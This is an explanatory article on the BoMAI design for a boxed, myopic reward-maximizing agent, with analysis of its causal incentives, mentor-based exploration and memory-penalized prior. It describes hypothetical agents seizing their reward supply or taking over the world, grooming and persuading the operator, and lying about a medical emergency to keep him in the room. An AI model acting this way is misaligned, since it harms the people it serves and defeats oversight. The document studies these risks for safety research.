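# Putting the Operator in the Box: Asymptotically Unambitious Agents and the Incentive to Influence People

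## What it means to put the operator in the box

Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) is a theoretical design for an artificial agent that works for reward in a sealed room with a human operator. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proposed it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* to address a long-standing worry in AI safety that a capable enough agent built to maximize reward would try to take control of whatever supplies the reward and of any people who stand in the way. They argue that an agent in this room, once it has learned enough, has no reason to reshape the world outside. Nobody could run the design as written, because it requires simulating the entire world many times over, so it has to be judged on its reasoning.

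### Reward, and the reason to seize it

Reinforcement learning is a way to get a machine to do a task without specifying how. At each timestep, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation (data about what happened) and a reward (a number). The agent learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Cohen and colleagues divide this approach into three parts: constructing a reward signal that expresses our satisfaction with the agent, designing an algorithm that learns to maximize it, and making sure that doing the task earns more reward than anything else the agent could do.

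The last part is the difficult one. With a weak agent it mostly takes care, but it may be impossible with an agent that can outmanoeuvre people, because such an agent could take over the supply of reward, set every future reward to the maximum and stop anyone from undoing it. Cohen and colleagues call this "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent expects 10,000 more timesteps, with rewards between 0 and 1, and that honest work would earn it 0.7 per step, or 7,000 in total. It could instead spend 1,000 steps trying to seize the reward supply, earning nothing in the meantime. If it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 on each of the remaining 9,000 steps. Even if failure leaves it with nothing, the plan has a higher expected reward than honest work once its chance of success passes about 78%. If the agent's horizon is only 500 steps,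 the plan earns nothing at any probability of success, because it takes longer than the period over which the agent counts rewards.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, make the same point with AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter described in 2005. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and shifts its belief towards those that predict well. One such hypothesis is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If AIXI could then take over the world and control which key is pressed, it would find a way to do so and follow it. The argument shows what a reward maximizer would do with such an opportunity, not whether any given agent has one. It does explain why more careful engineering is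 an unsatisfying reply, because no designer can close every loophole against an agent with arbitrary power, even if each known case of a program gaming its objective can be read as a designer's mistake.

A control incentive is a reason to influence something because doing so would change the reward. In 2008, Steve Omohundro raised the more general worry that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, meaning a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals. Cohen and colleagues call this the Instrumental Convergence Thesis and offer BoMAI as an exception.

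### Moving the wall

An older response to power-seeking is to confine the machine. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this approach in 2012 under the name "oracle AI", an isolated system that only answers questions. The person asking is usually imagined outside the confinement, where he reads the answer and returns to other activities. Cohen and colleagues list the oracle among their influences, but their design encloses the operator in a room with the computer.

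The position of the wall matters because a reader outside the box could act on the agent's text while the agent still has rewards to come. At step 10, with 90 timesteps of reward left, the text might persuade him to run a program or hire somebody, and the results could get back to the keyboard that supplies the rewards well before step 100. The agent could then influence its own rewards through him without leaving the box.

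Michael Cohen raised a case of exactly this kind in the comments under his forum post on the design, Cohen (2019), *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Wei Dai had asked whether "AI safety via debate" would count as safe in Cohen's sense. In that 2018 proposal, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Cohen answered that it would not be safe, because either debater has an incentive to get the judge to create another AI that takes over the world, replaces the judge and settles the debate in that debater's favour. Cohen and colleagues later proposed a fix, a variant of BoMAI in which both debaters are shut in with the judge and both lose if the door opens before the debate is over.

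The operator is in the box to widen the range of tasks the agent can be given. Cohen and colleagues write that "Having a human in the loop is not a safety measure". For a simple task, an automatic reward-giver would do. Cohen's example on the forum is a machine that reads the agent's text as an amino acid sequence, synthesizes the protein, measures some feature of it and returns a reward accordingly. But nobody knows how to write a program that rewards good arguments or a promising research agenda, so a person has to judge those. The operator sits inside because a person outside would give the agent a way to influence the outside world, which the box is meant to prevent. He is also the only component of the room that leaves afterwards, and much of the difficulty in judging the design comes from that.

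### One episode

BoMAI runs in episodes, each with a fixed number of timesteps, *m*. The operator, the person shut in with the agent, starts each episode, and the door locks when it begins. The computer has no connection to the outside, and its operating system is formally verified, meaning there is a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification.

The agent's action is a string of text, of limited length, on a screen. The operator reads it and types back an observation, which is also a string of text, and a reward between 0 and 1. Then the agent prints again. One of the tasks that Cohen and colleagues suggest is to ask for a promising agenda for cancer research, with an expert in the field as operator, who rewards each answer according to how plausible he finds it. The agent chooses its text to maximize the expected value of

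$$r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{m-1}$$

where the terms are the rewards of the current episode and no other. This is the sense in which the agent is myopic. With rewards capped at 1, the most it can get is *m*.

Myopia here limits the agent's objective, not its memory. The agent uses the whole record of earlier episodes to predict what the operator will type, and it does not assume that the world resets between episodes. An operator could ask for a screenplay outline in one episode and have the agent expand it section by section in later ones. The agent would use what it had learned about his taste, but it would not give up any reward in the current episode to please him in a later one.

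The operator can leave early by pressing a button, but the door opens only after the computer completes the episode, filling each remaining timestep with an empty observation and a reward of 0. If *m* is 100 and he presses the button with 40 steps left, the computer records 40 zeros before the door opens. If he never presses it, a time limit ends the episode. After the episode ends, the agent does nothing until an operator starts the next one and the door locks again. The door is therefore never open while a reward that the agent is working for is undecided. Because leaving early reduces the agent's reward, the agent has a reason to keep the operator in the room.

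### The mentor

A learning agent also has to explore, which means sometimes acting against its current beliefs in order to improve them. BoMAI explores by letting a second person, the mentor, act in its place for a whole episode. She can see the record of past interaction, and she chooses the text that appears on the screen. (Cohen and colleagues called the mentor the explorer in 2019.) The operator still types observations and rewards as before.

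At the start of each episode, the agent calculates how much it expects to learn from a handover about its environment and the mentor's habits. It then hands over with a probability proportional to that amount, capped at 1. The agent's initial uncertainty is finite, which limits how much it can learn, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of a handover goes to zero.

When Dai asked on the forum for the intuition behind using a person to explore, Cohen gave two reasons. First, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as whatever policy does the exploring would, so a human explorer ensures at least human-level performance. Second, the cleverer automatic exploration schemes he had considered suffer from "insatiable curiosity". An agent running one would have to try killing everyone to check that this did not somehow earn reward, whereas a human mentor can decline to try it.

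The operator types in the agent's rewards, so the agent has a strong incentive to influence him. The mentor shows the agent ways of acting but never enters a reward. In the 2019 design, she also sits in a sealed room and can leave only when the operator does. The 2021 paper doesn't specify where she sits, but a builder would have to, because if she read the record outside the sealed room during an episode, the agent could influence the outside world through her.

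### The argument for unambitiousness

With the setup in place, Cohen and colleagues give the intuition for the whole design in four steps:

1. BoMAI selects actions only to maximize the reward of its current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and his leaving ends the episode.
3. By that time every reward for the episode is already in.
4. So pushing the outside world in any particular direction is no use to the agent in getting the reward it is after.

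A causal diagram of the argument has no path from the agent's actions through the outside world to the rewards of the same episode.

The argument needs each of its first three steps for a different reason. Without the first, the agent could send the operator out on an errand in one episode and gain reward from it in the next. Without the second, someone could read the agent's answers and act on them while rewards are still pending, as an oracle's reader can. The third requires a reward to stay as the operator typed it, but the computer stores rewards in memory that somebody could in principle alter, so an agent might come to believe that a reward can change after it is entered.

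In the paper, an agent is "unambitious" if, according to its own world-model, it has no reason to influence the outside world. The world-model is the hypothesis the agent uses to predict observations and rewards from its actions. An agent in a perfectly sealed room would still be ambitious if it mistakenly predicted a benefit from outside power. The outside world is everything beyond the room. During an episode the operator is in the room, and so is his mind, so the argument does not protect him.

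Cohen's forum post originally called the agent "benign", which was a stronger claim than "unambitious", or at least sounded like one. Dai objected that the agent would hack the operator's mind to get maximum reward if it could. Cohen agreed, and the later title says "unambitious" because that is what he had formally shown. He still suspects that the agent is benign for its entire lifetime. The papers still use "benign" as a technical label for certain world-models, but the label doesn't imply that the agent will be kind to the operator.

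### Three years of revisions

The design changed enough between 2019 and 2021 that some objections apply to some versions but not others. Cohen posted the first version in early 2019, after submitting it to a conference but before he felt comfortable putting it where other researchers might cite it. He awarded $365 in prizes for criticism, split among eight comments. That version included an "amnesia antechamber", a second chamber the operator passed through on his way out. With some fixed probability, he had to take a drug causing retrograde amnesia before leaving. Cohen included the drug to support a proof about the agent's beliefs.

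Cohen and colleagues followed with a preprint at the end of May 2019. They kept the antechamber but said in a footnote that they hoped future research would find a way to avoid it. They changed the prior, which is the weight the agent gives each world-model before seeing any evidence. Christiano had pointed out that under the original prior the agent would behave very strangely at any finite time, whatever it did in the limit.

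*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020), the conference version, appeared in April 2020 in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference, under the same title as the preprint. In a note added to the forum post that February, Cohen described the conference version's prior as "totally different, and much better". The paper dropped the antechamber and two of the assumptions that had supported the old proof, and in their place added an assumption about how much memory different world-models need. The new prior penalized world-models that use a lot of memory during an episode, rather than slow ones. The 2021 journal paper extends the conference version by setting out the new prior in full and adding the boxed debate and a second variant that aims to make the operator better at predicting events.

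The complaint about drugging the operator therefore applies only to the 2019 version. But Dai's point about the operator's mind applies equally to the forum post and the 2021 paper, because none of the revisions changes what passes between the agent and the operator while the door is shut.

### What a judge of the design has to ask

The setup raises six questions. The first is whether, taken as described, it removes every reason for the agent to influence the outside world. The second is whether the agent comes to believe this, and how long that takes, since it acts on its world-model. Even if it does, the operator is in front of it for a whole episode, so the third question is what it could gain by persuading, deceiving or threatening him. The fourth is how he has changed by the time the door opens, and how those changes might affect other people, even though the agent gains nothing from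 them after the episode. The fifth, for physics and engineering, is whether the walls hold information in, as the first four assume. The last is whether an agent that can only talk to one locked-in person, and that earns its reward by satisfying him, is worth the effort of building.

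## Checking which incentives the setup removes

Cohen and colleagues use a causal diagram to check whether the agent has a reason to influence the outside world. Its nodes are the agent's actions, the observations and rewards, the state of the room and the state of the outside world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can directly affect the second. If no chain of arrows leads from an action through the outside world to a reward, the agent can't raise that reward by acting on the outside world, however clever it is.

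### Following the arrows

The drawing conventions come from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who use causal influence diagrams to work out an agent's incentives from the structure of its situation. Their 2021 paper, "Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective", uses the term "control incentive". An agent can have a control incentive on something only if the diagram contains a chain of arrows from one of the agent's actions to that thing, and from there to a reward that the agent counts.

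An older name for a control incentive, from the same group, is "actionable intervention incentive". "Actionable" means that the agent must be able to influence the thing in question. Suppose the operator slept badly and gives low rewards all day. His sleep belongs to the outside world and affects the episode's rewards, so the agent would earn more if he had slept well. But the agent has no control incentive over his sleep, because he slept before its first action.

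In episode 12, the agent's text appears on the screen, the operator reads it, and he types a reward. All of these steps happen inside the room and the reward counts, so the agent has a control incentive on the operator's opinion of the answer, his mood, his trust in the agent, and whether he reaches for the button. No designer could remove these steps and still have an agent that works for reward from a person, because good work earns its reward through the same steps.

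The chain through the outside world starts when an episode ends, because no arrow runs from the room to the outside while the door is shut. After episode 12, the operator leaves, talks to people, perhaps acts on what he has read, and comes back for episode 13. The state of the room in episode 13 therefore depends on the outside world, which depends on the room in episode 12. In the 2020 version, Cohen and colleagues point out that this dependence can be arbitrarily complex, given the size of the outside world. For example, the operator might praise the agent to his employer, who then assigns a more generous colleague to the next session. The agent would earn more in episode 13 because of something it printed in episode 12.

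That effect on reward is real, but the agent is not maximizing that reward when it chooses the text. In episode 12 it counts only that episode's rewards, all of which the computer has recorded before the door opens. By the time it counts the rewards of episode 13, its actions in episode 12 are in the past. The same is true of effects that carry over through the operator's memory and the computer's record, without passing through the outside world. The room is isolated only for the length of an episode, but the agent doesn't count rewards beyond that episode.

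The argument doesn't depend on keeping the agent ignorant of the outside world, either. Cohen and colleagues note that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists without ever observing it. It could know a lot about the operator's employer and still have no incentive to influence him. The diagram describes the real situation, which the agent may or may not come to believe. The paper concludes that "any power BoMAI would seek is bounded in scope to within the box", and the box includes the operator.

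### Grooming across episodes and persuasion within one

A chain of arrows shows only that influence is possible. Whether influence increases the agent's total reward depends on the numbers, and the ones that follow are invented. Grooming here means that the agent gives up some reward now to make the operator more generous later.

Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per episode, or 7.0 over ten episodes. Grooming earns 0.6 in the first episode, because flattery takes time away from the work, and then 1.0 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9.6. An agent that counts all ten episodes grooms the operator. BoMAI compares only 0.6 with 0.7, so it does the honest work. The same comparison applies in every later episode, so it never starts grooming.

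BoMAI could also face a similar choice within a single ten-step episode. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step, or 7.0 in total. If BoMAI spends the first step persuading the operator instead, it earns only 0.3 for that step, because he notices that it hasn't answered his question, but he then gives it 1.0 for each of the remaining nine. The total is 9.3, so BoMAI persuades him. Myopia doesn't prevent this, because the extra reward arrives before the door opens.

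On these numbers, the agent would use up to four of the ten steps for persuasion, since four steps at 0.3 and six at 1.0 earn 7.2, while honesty earns 7 and five steps of each earn only 6.5. In an episode of 100 steps, it would use up to 42. If one step of persuasion fails and the operator goes back to giving 0.7, persuasion beats honesty at any success rate above about 15%. If he responds to a failed attempt with zeros for the rest of the episode, the success rate has to be above about 74%. Whether persuasion beats honesty therefore depends heavily on how persuadable he is and how he reacts when he notices an attempt, and we can't determine either from the diagram.

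Myopia also removes the incentive to groom the operator but adds no incentive against it. Suppose two answers would each earn a reward of 0.7 in the current episode, and one of them would also make the operator more generous next week. BoMAI ranks them equally and breaks ties arbitrarily, so it could output the answer that grooms him, though it would not search for such an answer or give up any reward to produce it.

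### Myopia without enclosure, and enclosure without myopia

Suppose the agent is myopic but the operator has a phone. Like someone reading an oracle's answers, he can then act on the outside world for the agent, and a plan that relies on this pays off only if it produces results before the episode ends. A designer could shorten the episodes, but he would have to know how quickly the agent could get something done through a person with a phone, and that time presumably shrinks as the agent becomes more capable. He doesn't need to know this if the room reliably cuts the operator off from the outside world during the episode.

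Cohen and colleagues describe an incentive that comes back in this way in one variant of their setup. Instead of typing a reward, the operator ends each episode by stating how likely he thinks some event is. The agent's objective is the expected accuracy of that forecast, scored by the logarithm of the probability he gave to what actually happened. The obvious way to do well is to inform the operator, but if the room were open, the agent would also have a reason to seize power outside and replace him with a better forecaster.

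If the setup keeps the room but the agent maximizes reward over all future episodes, it has the usual reasons to seek power. What it does in episode 12 can change the outside world and so raise its reward in episode 13, although its influence can't reach the outside world until the door opens. The agent gets zero reward for the remaining steps if the operator leaves early, but this hardly deters it. For example, if each of an episode's 100 steps is worth 0.7 and the agent sends the operator on an errand with ten steps left, it loses 7. If the errand raises the total reward of every later episode from 70 to 100, the agent recovers that loss within the first quarter of the next episode. It could also avoid the loss by asking the operator to run the errand after the episode ends normally.

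| Design | Reason to influence the outside world | Reason to groom the operator for later episodes | Reason to persuade him for reward in this episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic and enclosed (BoMAI) | No | No | Yes |
| Myopic, not enclosed | Yes, if the results come back before the episode ends | No | Yes |
| Enclosed, not myopic | Yes, through later episodes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | Yes | Yes | Yes |

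### The incentive to keep the operator in the room

Because every remaining step is worth 0 once the operator presses the button, the agent has a control incentive on his decision to leave.

In the comments under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai gave a case where the agent's incentive to keep the operator in the box could harm the operator's health. The operator describes some symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency medical treatment. He does, but if the agent prints "yes", he will leave and the rewards will stop, so it prints "no". Suppose the episode has 100 steps and the operator gives a reward of 0.8 at each. The agent earns a total of 8 if an honest answer sends him out at step 10, and 80 if false reassurance keeps him there to the end.

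Cohen replied that BoMAI can only do tasks that the operator can convert into a reward without leaving. These include giving an answer to a difficult question that sounds plausible to the operator, but not giving the true answer. He thought this covered Dai's example, but it seems to cover only part of it. If the operator would recognize the correct diagnosis as soon as he read it, he could give it the maximum reward of 1, bringing the agent's total to 8.2. An agent that never mentioned the diagnosis would still earn 80. The operator can judge the answer in this version, but giving the right answer leaves the agent with 90 later rewards of zero, which no single reward he can type would make up for.

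The conflict is easy to see in an emergency, but the incentive also exists in ordinary sessions. If a cancer researcher could have a good research agenda by step 10 and go home, the agent gets more reward by giving him the agenda a little at a time.

Dai later suggested a fix. BoMAI works out its policy for the whole episode at the start, so the operator doesn't need to enter a reward at every step. He could enter one total whenever he liked, or enter several and let the last one count. Cohen agreed that the operator could give just one reward, and that giving it could end the episode. In the medical case, the agent would then compare how the operator would rate an honest answer and a false one. If the ratings are 0.9 and 0.8, it tells him the truth, he types 0.9, and he leaves for the hospital.

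Dai expected this repair to solve only part of his problem. It removes only the reward for the length of the operator's stay. A frightened operator may rate good news above bad, and if he would give 0.95 for reassurance, the agent still lies to him. The agent also has a reason to keep him in the room until he enters a rating, and to keep him talking if more conversation would raise it.

In the published papers, the agent still receives a reward at every step, and the rewards after an early exit are zero. An operator could adopt the repair without changing the algorithm by typing 0 at every step until he is satisfied, then giving one rating and pressing the button. The agent would have to learn from experience that he scores this way, and it would get less feedback to learn from. The argument about the outside world would still hold, because he would enter his rating before the door opened.

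The boxed debate has a slightly different exit problem. Both debaters lose if the door opens before the end, so a debater who expects to win has a reason to keep the judge inside. A debater who is certain to lose anyway is indifferent to whether the judge leaves early.

### Trades between episodes and repeated episodes

So far the agent in each episode has behaved like a separate agent with its own goal. A commenter under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* asked whether these agents might cooperate anyway. The agent in episode 117 could realize that the agents in episodes 116 and 118 run the same program, and it could trade rewards with them "acausally". In an acausal trade, each party does its share because it expects the others to reason as it does, even though it can't influence them. If this worked, a series of myopic episodes could behave like one agent with a long horizon, and grooming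 would again be worthwhile.

Suppose that grooming the operator lowers the reward of the current episode by 0.1 and raises the reward of the next one by 0.3. An agent that groomed in every episode would earn 0.9 in each one after the first, instead of 0.7. Cohen replied that BoMAI is "a causal decision theorist", meaning that it judges an action only by what the action causes. By the time episode 117 begins, the agent has either groomed the operator in episode 116 or it hasn't. If it has, it can earn 0.9 in episode 117 by grooming again or 1.0 by doing honest work. If it hasn't, it can earn 0.6 by grooming or 0.7 by doing honest work. Honest work earns more in both cases, so the agent never starts grooming.

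This follows from how BoMAI plans. At the start of an episode, it picks the policy with the highest expected reward under its most probable world-model. It takes the earlier episodes as a fixed record and does not treat its present choice as evidence about what an earlier agent did.

The commenter also asked whether, if episode 117 starts badly, the agent might manipulate the outside world so that the episode happens many more times, mostly with a higher reward. Cohen answered that each world-model takes in one string of actions for episode 117 and outputs one string of observations and rewards, so the episode doesn't happen twice in any of them. A follow-up comment strengthened the worry by pointing out that an agent that cares only about its current run might still benefit from well-rewarded copies, because it would then probably be one of them. With 99 such copies and one original, an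 agent that can't tell which it is would put its chance of a high reward at 99% or more.

Cohen granted that one could construct a world-model in which the agent's reward is the reward given to a randomly chosen instance of its program. But the operator would have to leave the room before anyone could start the copies. The worry is then of the same kind as the one about somebody altering the stored rewards after the door opens, since both depend on whether the agent settles on a mistaken model of where its reward comes from. Cohen added that experience would rule out the copying model if two instances ever received different observations or rewards.

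Another concern in the thread was that a causal decision theorist may have reasons to create agents that are not causal decision theorists. As before, the answer was that BoMAI could do this only through a message to the operator, who would have to leave through the door to build such an agent. Cohen also suggested, while warning that he could easily be wrong, that causal decision theory gives an agent no reason to change itself as long as its choice of policy affects the world only through its actions. That condition would fail if somebody could simulate the agent in advance and act on the result.

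These replies are convincing for BoMAI because Cohen and colleagues specified exactly how it plans. They don't necessarily apply to a trained system that only approximates BoMAI. For example, if training selected systems by their performance over many episodes, it could favour one that gives up reward in the current episode to do better in later ones.

### When the mentor takes over

The mentor also chooses texts that the operator rewards, so the agent might have a reason to influence her as well. Whether it does depends on when she acts. At the start of each episode, BoMAI hands over to her with probability

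$$p = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \mathrm{IG}\}$$

where η is a positive constant that the designer chooses and IG is the expected information gain, which measures how far the agent expects its beliefs to move if she takes the episode. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions.)

Suppose η is 1, the agent is evenly split between two hypotheses about the mentor, and one episode with her would settle which is right. The expected information gain is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the agent hands control to her with probability 0.69. Once the agent is 99% sure of one hypothesis, the expected gain and the probability both fall to about 0.06. The agent makes this random choice before the first action, and it holds for the whole episode.

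Write *p*ᵢ for the probability of a handover in episode *i*. The proof that it goes to zero comes from the Limited Exploration Theorem, in which Cohen and colleagues put a finite bound on the expected sum of its squares:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} p_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)} \;<\; \infty$$

The proof treats uncertainty as a budget:

1. The agent has a chance *p* of handing over, so the information it expects to gain from an episode is at least *p* × IG.
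2. Since *p* is never more than η × IG, IG is at least *p*/η.
3. The expected gain in each episode is therefore at least *p*²/η.
4. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, the entropy Ent(*w*) of its prior, and it can't learn more than that in total. So the squares must have a finite sum.

The denominator contains the prior weights of the mentor's true policy, *w*(πʰ), and of the true world-model, *w*(μ). They appear because the budget is stated in terms of the agent's own expectations, which average over every hypothesis it considers, and the truth is only one of these.

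The bound can be enormous. If η is 1, the entropy is 100 and the truth has a joint prior weight of one in a million, the bound is 100 million, which barely constrains how often handovers happen during a real operator's working life. The theorem also doesn't imply that the handovers ever stop. If the probability in episode *i* were *i* to the power −0.6, it would be about 1.6% in episode 1,000 and 0.025% in episode 1,000,000. The squares of these probabilities have a finite sum but the probabilities themselves do not, so the mentor would keep coming back, though less and less often. Cohen and colleagues suggest that many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor, or that the designers could dismiss her once they were satisfied with the agent's performance. Dismissing her would remove any guarantee of further improvement.

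### The standard that the mentor sets

The handovers make the Human-Level Intelligence Theorem possible. Let *V*ᴮ be the reward that the agent can expect in episode *i*, given everything that has happened up to then, and let *V*ʰ be the reward that the mentor could expect if she took that whole episode. With probability 1,

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\,\left(V^{B}_i - V^{h}_i\right) \ge 0$$

For any margin, however small, the agent's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

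The proof depends on the agent's predictions becoming accurate. Its predictions of what would happen if the mentor took over must become accurate, because otherwise it would still have something to learn from her and the probability of a handover would not go to zero. Its predictions about its own policy become accurate because it keeps following that policy and observing the results. The agent always picks the policy with the highest predicted reward. Suppose its predictions are within half a point of the truth and the mentor would earn 70. The agent predicts at least 69.5 for her policy, so the policy it picks has a predicted reward of at least 69.5 and an actual reward of at least 69. The proof assumes that the agent gives some weight from the start to the true models of the world and the mentor.

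The theorem covers the agent's reward but not how the agent earns it. Cohen and colleagues call the result human-level intelligence because it holds regardless of which tasks lead to high reward. For the same reason, the agent could match a competent mentor's reward by persuading the operator to be generous, without doing work as good as the mentor's.

### Influencing the mentor

The mentor can read the agent's earlier texts, so the agent could influence what she does later, but it would gain nothing by doing so. Only one of them chooses the texts in any given episode, so the agent can't raise an episode's rewards by influencing what she does in that episode. What it prints in episode 12 may change what she prints in episode 15, but in episode 12 the agent doesn't count rewards from episode 15. For the same reason, it has no incentive to cause or prevent a later handover.

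This would change if the agent could consult the mentor during an episode, at the steps where it was unsure. A chain of arrows would then run from its earlier texts, through her, to rewards that it still counts. Take the sick operator again, with 100 steps at 0.8, and suppose the mentor chooses the text at step 50. If she would tell him to see a doctor, the agent stands to lose 40 points from the last 50 steps. So it has a reason to write the first 49 texts to make her think he is well, or to avoid whatever triggers the consultation. Asking her only about the difficult steps would therefore give the agent a control incentive on her, even though it would look like a sensible way to save her time.

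The later papers don't say where the mentor sits, though the box that Cohen and colleagues design in the appendix of the 2020 version holds only one person. If she sits outside it, she has to read what the operator types and send her reply to his screen, so information crosses the wall in both directions while the door is shut. This doesn't give the agent a control incentive in an episode that she controls, because the agent isn't choosing any texts. But in an episode that the agent controls, information could leave the box through the same connection, so a builder would have to disconnect it for those episodes or seal her in the box as well.

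The mentor may also change simply because she reads so much of the agent's work, and the human-level guarantee changes with her. The theorem compares the agent with the mentor as she would act after everything that has actually happened. It doesn't compare the agent with the mentor as she was on her first day. Her policy in the formalism can depend on the whole record, so the proof still holds if the record changes her. Suppose she would once have earned 80 in an episode, but after reading 200 episodes of the agent's arguments she has come to rely on them and would earn 65. The agent now has to reach only 65. (Changes from other sources, such as a conversation with the operator over lunch, fit the formalism less well, since the record doesn't contain them.)

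The mentor's expected reward could also rise for a bad reason. If she learns from the record that the operator likes flattery and starts to flatter him, she might earn 90. The agent would then have to match a higher reward that came from worse work. A designer could bring in new mentors who had not read the record, but they would probably do worse on a project that runs over many episodes, which would lower the standard too.

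## Checking what the agent comes to believe about the outside world

The causal diagram of the real room has no route from the agent's text through the outside world to the rewards of the current episode. BoMAI is unambitious only if its world-model also has no such route. Cohen and colleagues found a world-model that has one and still fits all of the agent's experience. Most of the mathematics behind their safety result is meant to keep the agent from settling on that model.

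When the operator types 0.7, the computer stores 0.7 in a memory cell, which is still there after the door opens. An agent might believe that its reward is whatever number the cell ends up holding. It could then try to raise its reward by tricking the operator into starting a process, once he is outside, that leads someone to overwrite the cell. Cohen wrote under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that it took him months to notice this possibility.

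### Two models that fit the same record

Two hypotheses about reward are the typed-reward model, in which reward is what the operator types, and the stored-reward model, in which reward is what the memory finally holds. In an invented example, the operator types 0 until the last step and then gives one rating for the whole session. A plain answer would get 0.7. An answer that also persuades him to do a favour outside would get 0.6, because he would mark it down for the odd request, but under the stored-reward model, the favour has a 50% chance of ending with a 1 in the memory cell.

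An agent that plans with the typed-reward model expects 0.7 from the plain answer and 0.6 from asking for the favour, so it gives the plain answer. An agent that plans with the stored-reward model expects 0.8 from asking for the favour (half of 1 plus half of 0.6), so it asks. It would do so at any chance of success above 25%. The agent now has a control incentive on what the operator does after he leaves, although nothing about the real room has changed.

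Experience doesn't settle which model is right. After each episode, the agent multiplies each world-model's weight by the probability that model gave to what happened. If nobody has ever altered the memory, the typed number and the stored number have always matched, so both models gave the record the same probability. The ratio of their weights therefore stays the same, however many episodes the agent sees. The agent's predictions do become accurate, as the human-level result requires, but only for the texts that it and the mentor actually print, and the two models disagree only about a text that nobody has printed.

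Which world-model the agent uses therefore depends on the prior. BoMAI plans with only the most probable world-model, so if the stored-reward model were even slightly more probable than the others, the agent would act as though that model were certain. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee reassuring behaviour.

### Freezing the outside world during an episode

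Cohen and colleagues can't simply delete the stored-reward model from the list. The list has to include the true world-model, which nobody can write down, so they include every model that a certain kind of computer could compute. They choose a kind of computer on which models like the stored-reward model use more memory, and they penalize memory use.

The computer is a variant of the Turing machine, an idealized device that reads and writes symbols on tapes, one cell at a time, by following a finite table of rules. The symbols it is reading and its current internal state, one of a finite number, determine which rule it follows. Each world-model is one such machine. It reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits, which let it represent chance, from another. It writes observations and rewards on a third. For working memory, it has an unlimited tape and a short tape of ℓ cells.

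The machine alternates between two phases:

1. Between episodes, it can compute on the unlimited tape for as long as it likes, but it can't write any observation or reward.
2. When it moves on to the first action of an episode, its head on the unlimited tape locks in place. It now has to produce all *m* observations and rewards with the ℓ cells of the short tape.
3. After the last step of the episode, the unlimited tape unlocks and the output tape locks.

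The typed-reward model fits this machine well. Between episodes 12 and 13, it can use the unlimited tape to simulate the operator's journey home, his conversations and his employer in any detail. It then needs only a description of the room as he sits down again. During episode 13 it tracks only the room, and a finite tape is enough because a sealed room has finitely many configurations. The model stops simulating the outside world while the door is shut and simulates the missed time afterwards, which loses no accuracy if the room really is sealed.

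The stored-reward model can't put the work off this way. It has to write the last reward of episode 12 before the unlimited tape unlocks, yet that reward depends on what the operator does after he leaves. So the model has to work out what he does later, as well as everything in the room, on the short tape, which intuitively takes more cells.

### How severe the penalty has to be

The space penalty multiplies a world-model's prior weight by β to the power ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Each extra cell on the short tape multiplies the weight by β again.

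Suppose a harmful model needs 10 more cells than the benign one. At β = 0.5, this reduces its prior weight by a factor of 1,024. But the prior also depends on which machine computes the model, and that might favor the harmful one by a factor of a million. The harmful model would then start with about 977 times the weight of the benign one, and it would stay ahead if the evidence never distinguished them. At β = 0.1, the penalty is a factor of ten billion, so the benign model starts with 10,000 times the weight of the harmful one. The two start with equal weight at a β of about 0.25.

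But if the harmful model needs only one extra cell, β must be below one in a million to overcome the same advantage. Nobody knows how many extra cells a harmful model would need or how large an advantage it might have in other respects, which is why the result covers the limit as β approaches zero and doesn't give a specific value.

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues left open how the prior should depend on the machine. Cohen and colleagues filled this in a year later, with a weight proportional to

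$$\frac{1}{S^2 N_S}\,\beta^{\,\ell+\log_2 S}$$

where *S* is the number of internal states the machine has and *N* with the subscript *S* is the number of machines with that many states. The logarithm is there because a machine can also remember things by being in one state rather than another, and doubling the number of states is worth one more cell of memory. Without that term, a model could keep track of the outside world in its internal states and escape the penalty. The fraction in front shares out weight among machines of the same size. With this prior the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, as the proof that the handovers to the mentor become rare requires.

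A severe penalty slows the agent's learning. The true world-model needs many cells because it has to simulate a room with a person in it, and cruder models need fewer. Suppose it needs 1,000 more cells than a cruder model, and each episode's data favour it by 32 to 1. Ignoring the rest of the prior, the two models have equal weight after 200 episodes at β = 0.5, after about 665 at β = 0.1, and after nearly 4,000 at a β of one in a million. The true model catches up for any β, since the penalty applies once while the evidence accumulates, but a smaller β prolongs the period in which the agent plans with a cruder model.

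### What counts as a benign world-model

To prove that the agent ends up with the right kind of model, Cohen and colleagues need a definition of the right kind. They can't define it by looking for the part of the model that represents the outside world, because a machine that writes numbers on a tape needn't have any part that a person would recognize as such. Instead, they ask which real quantity the model's rewards match. The definition has three parts:

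- A *real-world feature* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the real world, though not necessarily to every state. It must take a value at least once between any two consecutive actions.
- A world-model *models* a feature if, for every possible sequence of actions, its rewards have the same probability distribution as the feature would have in the real world after those actions.
- A world-model is *benign* if it models a feature that is not causally descended from outside events that are themselves causally descended from the current episode's actions.

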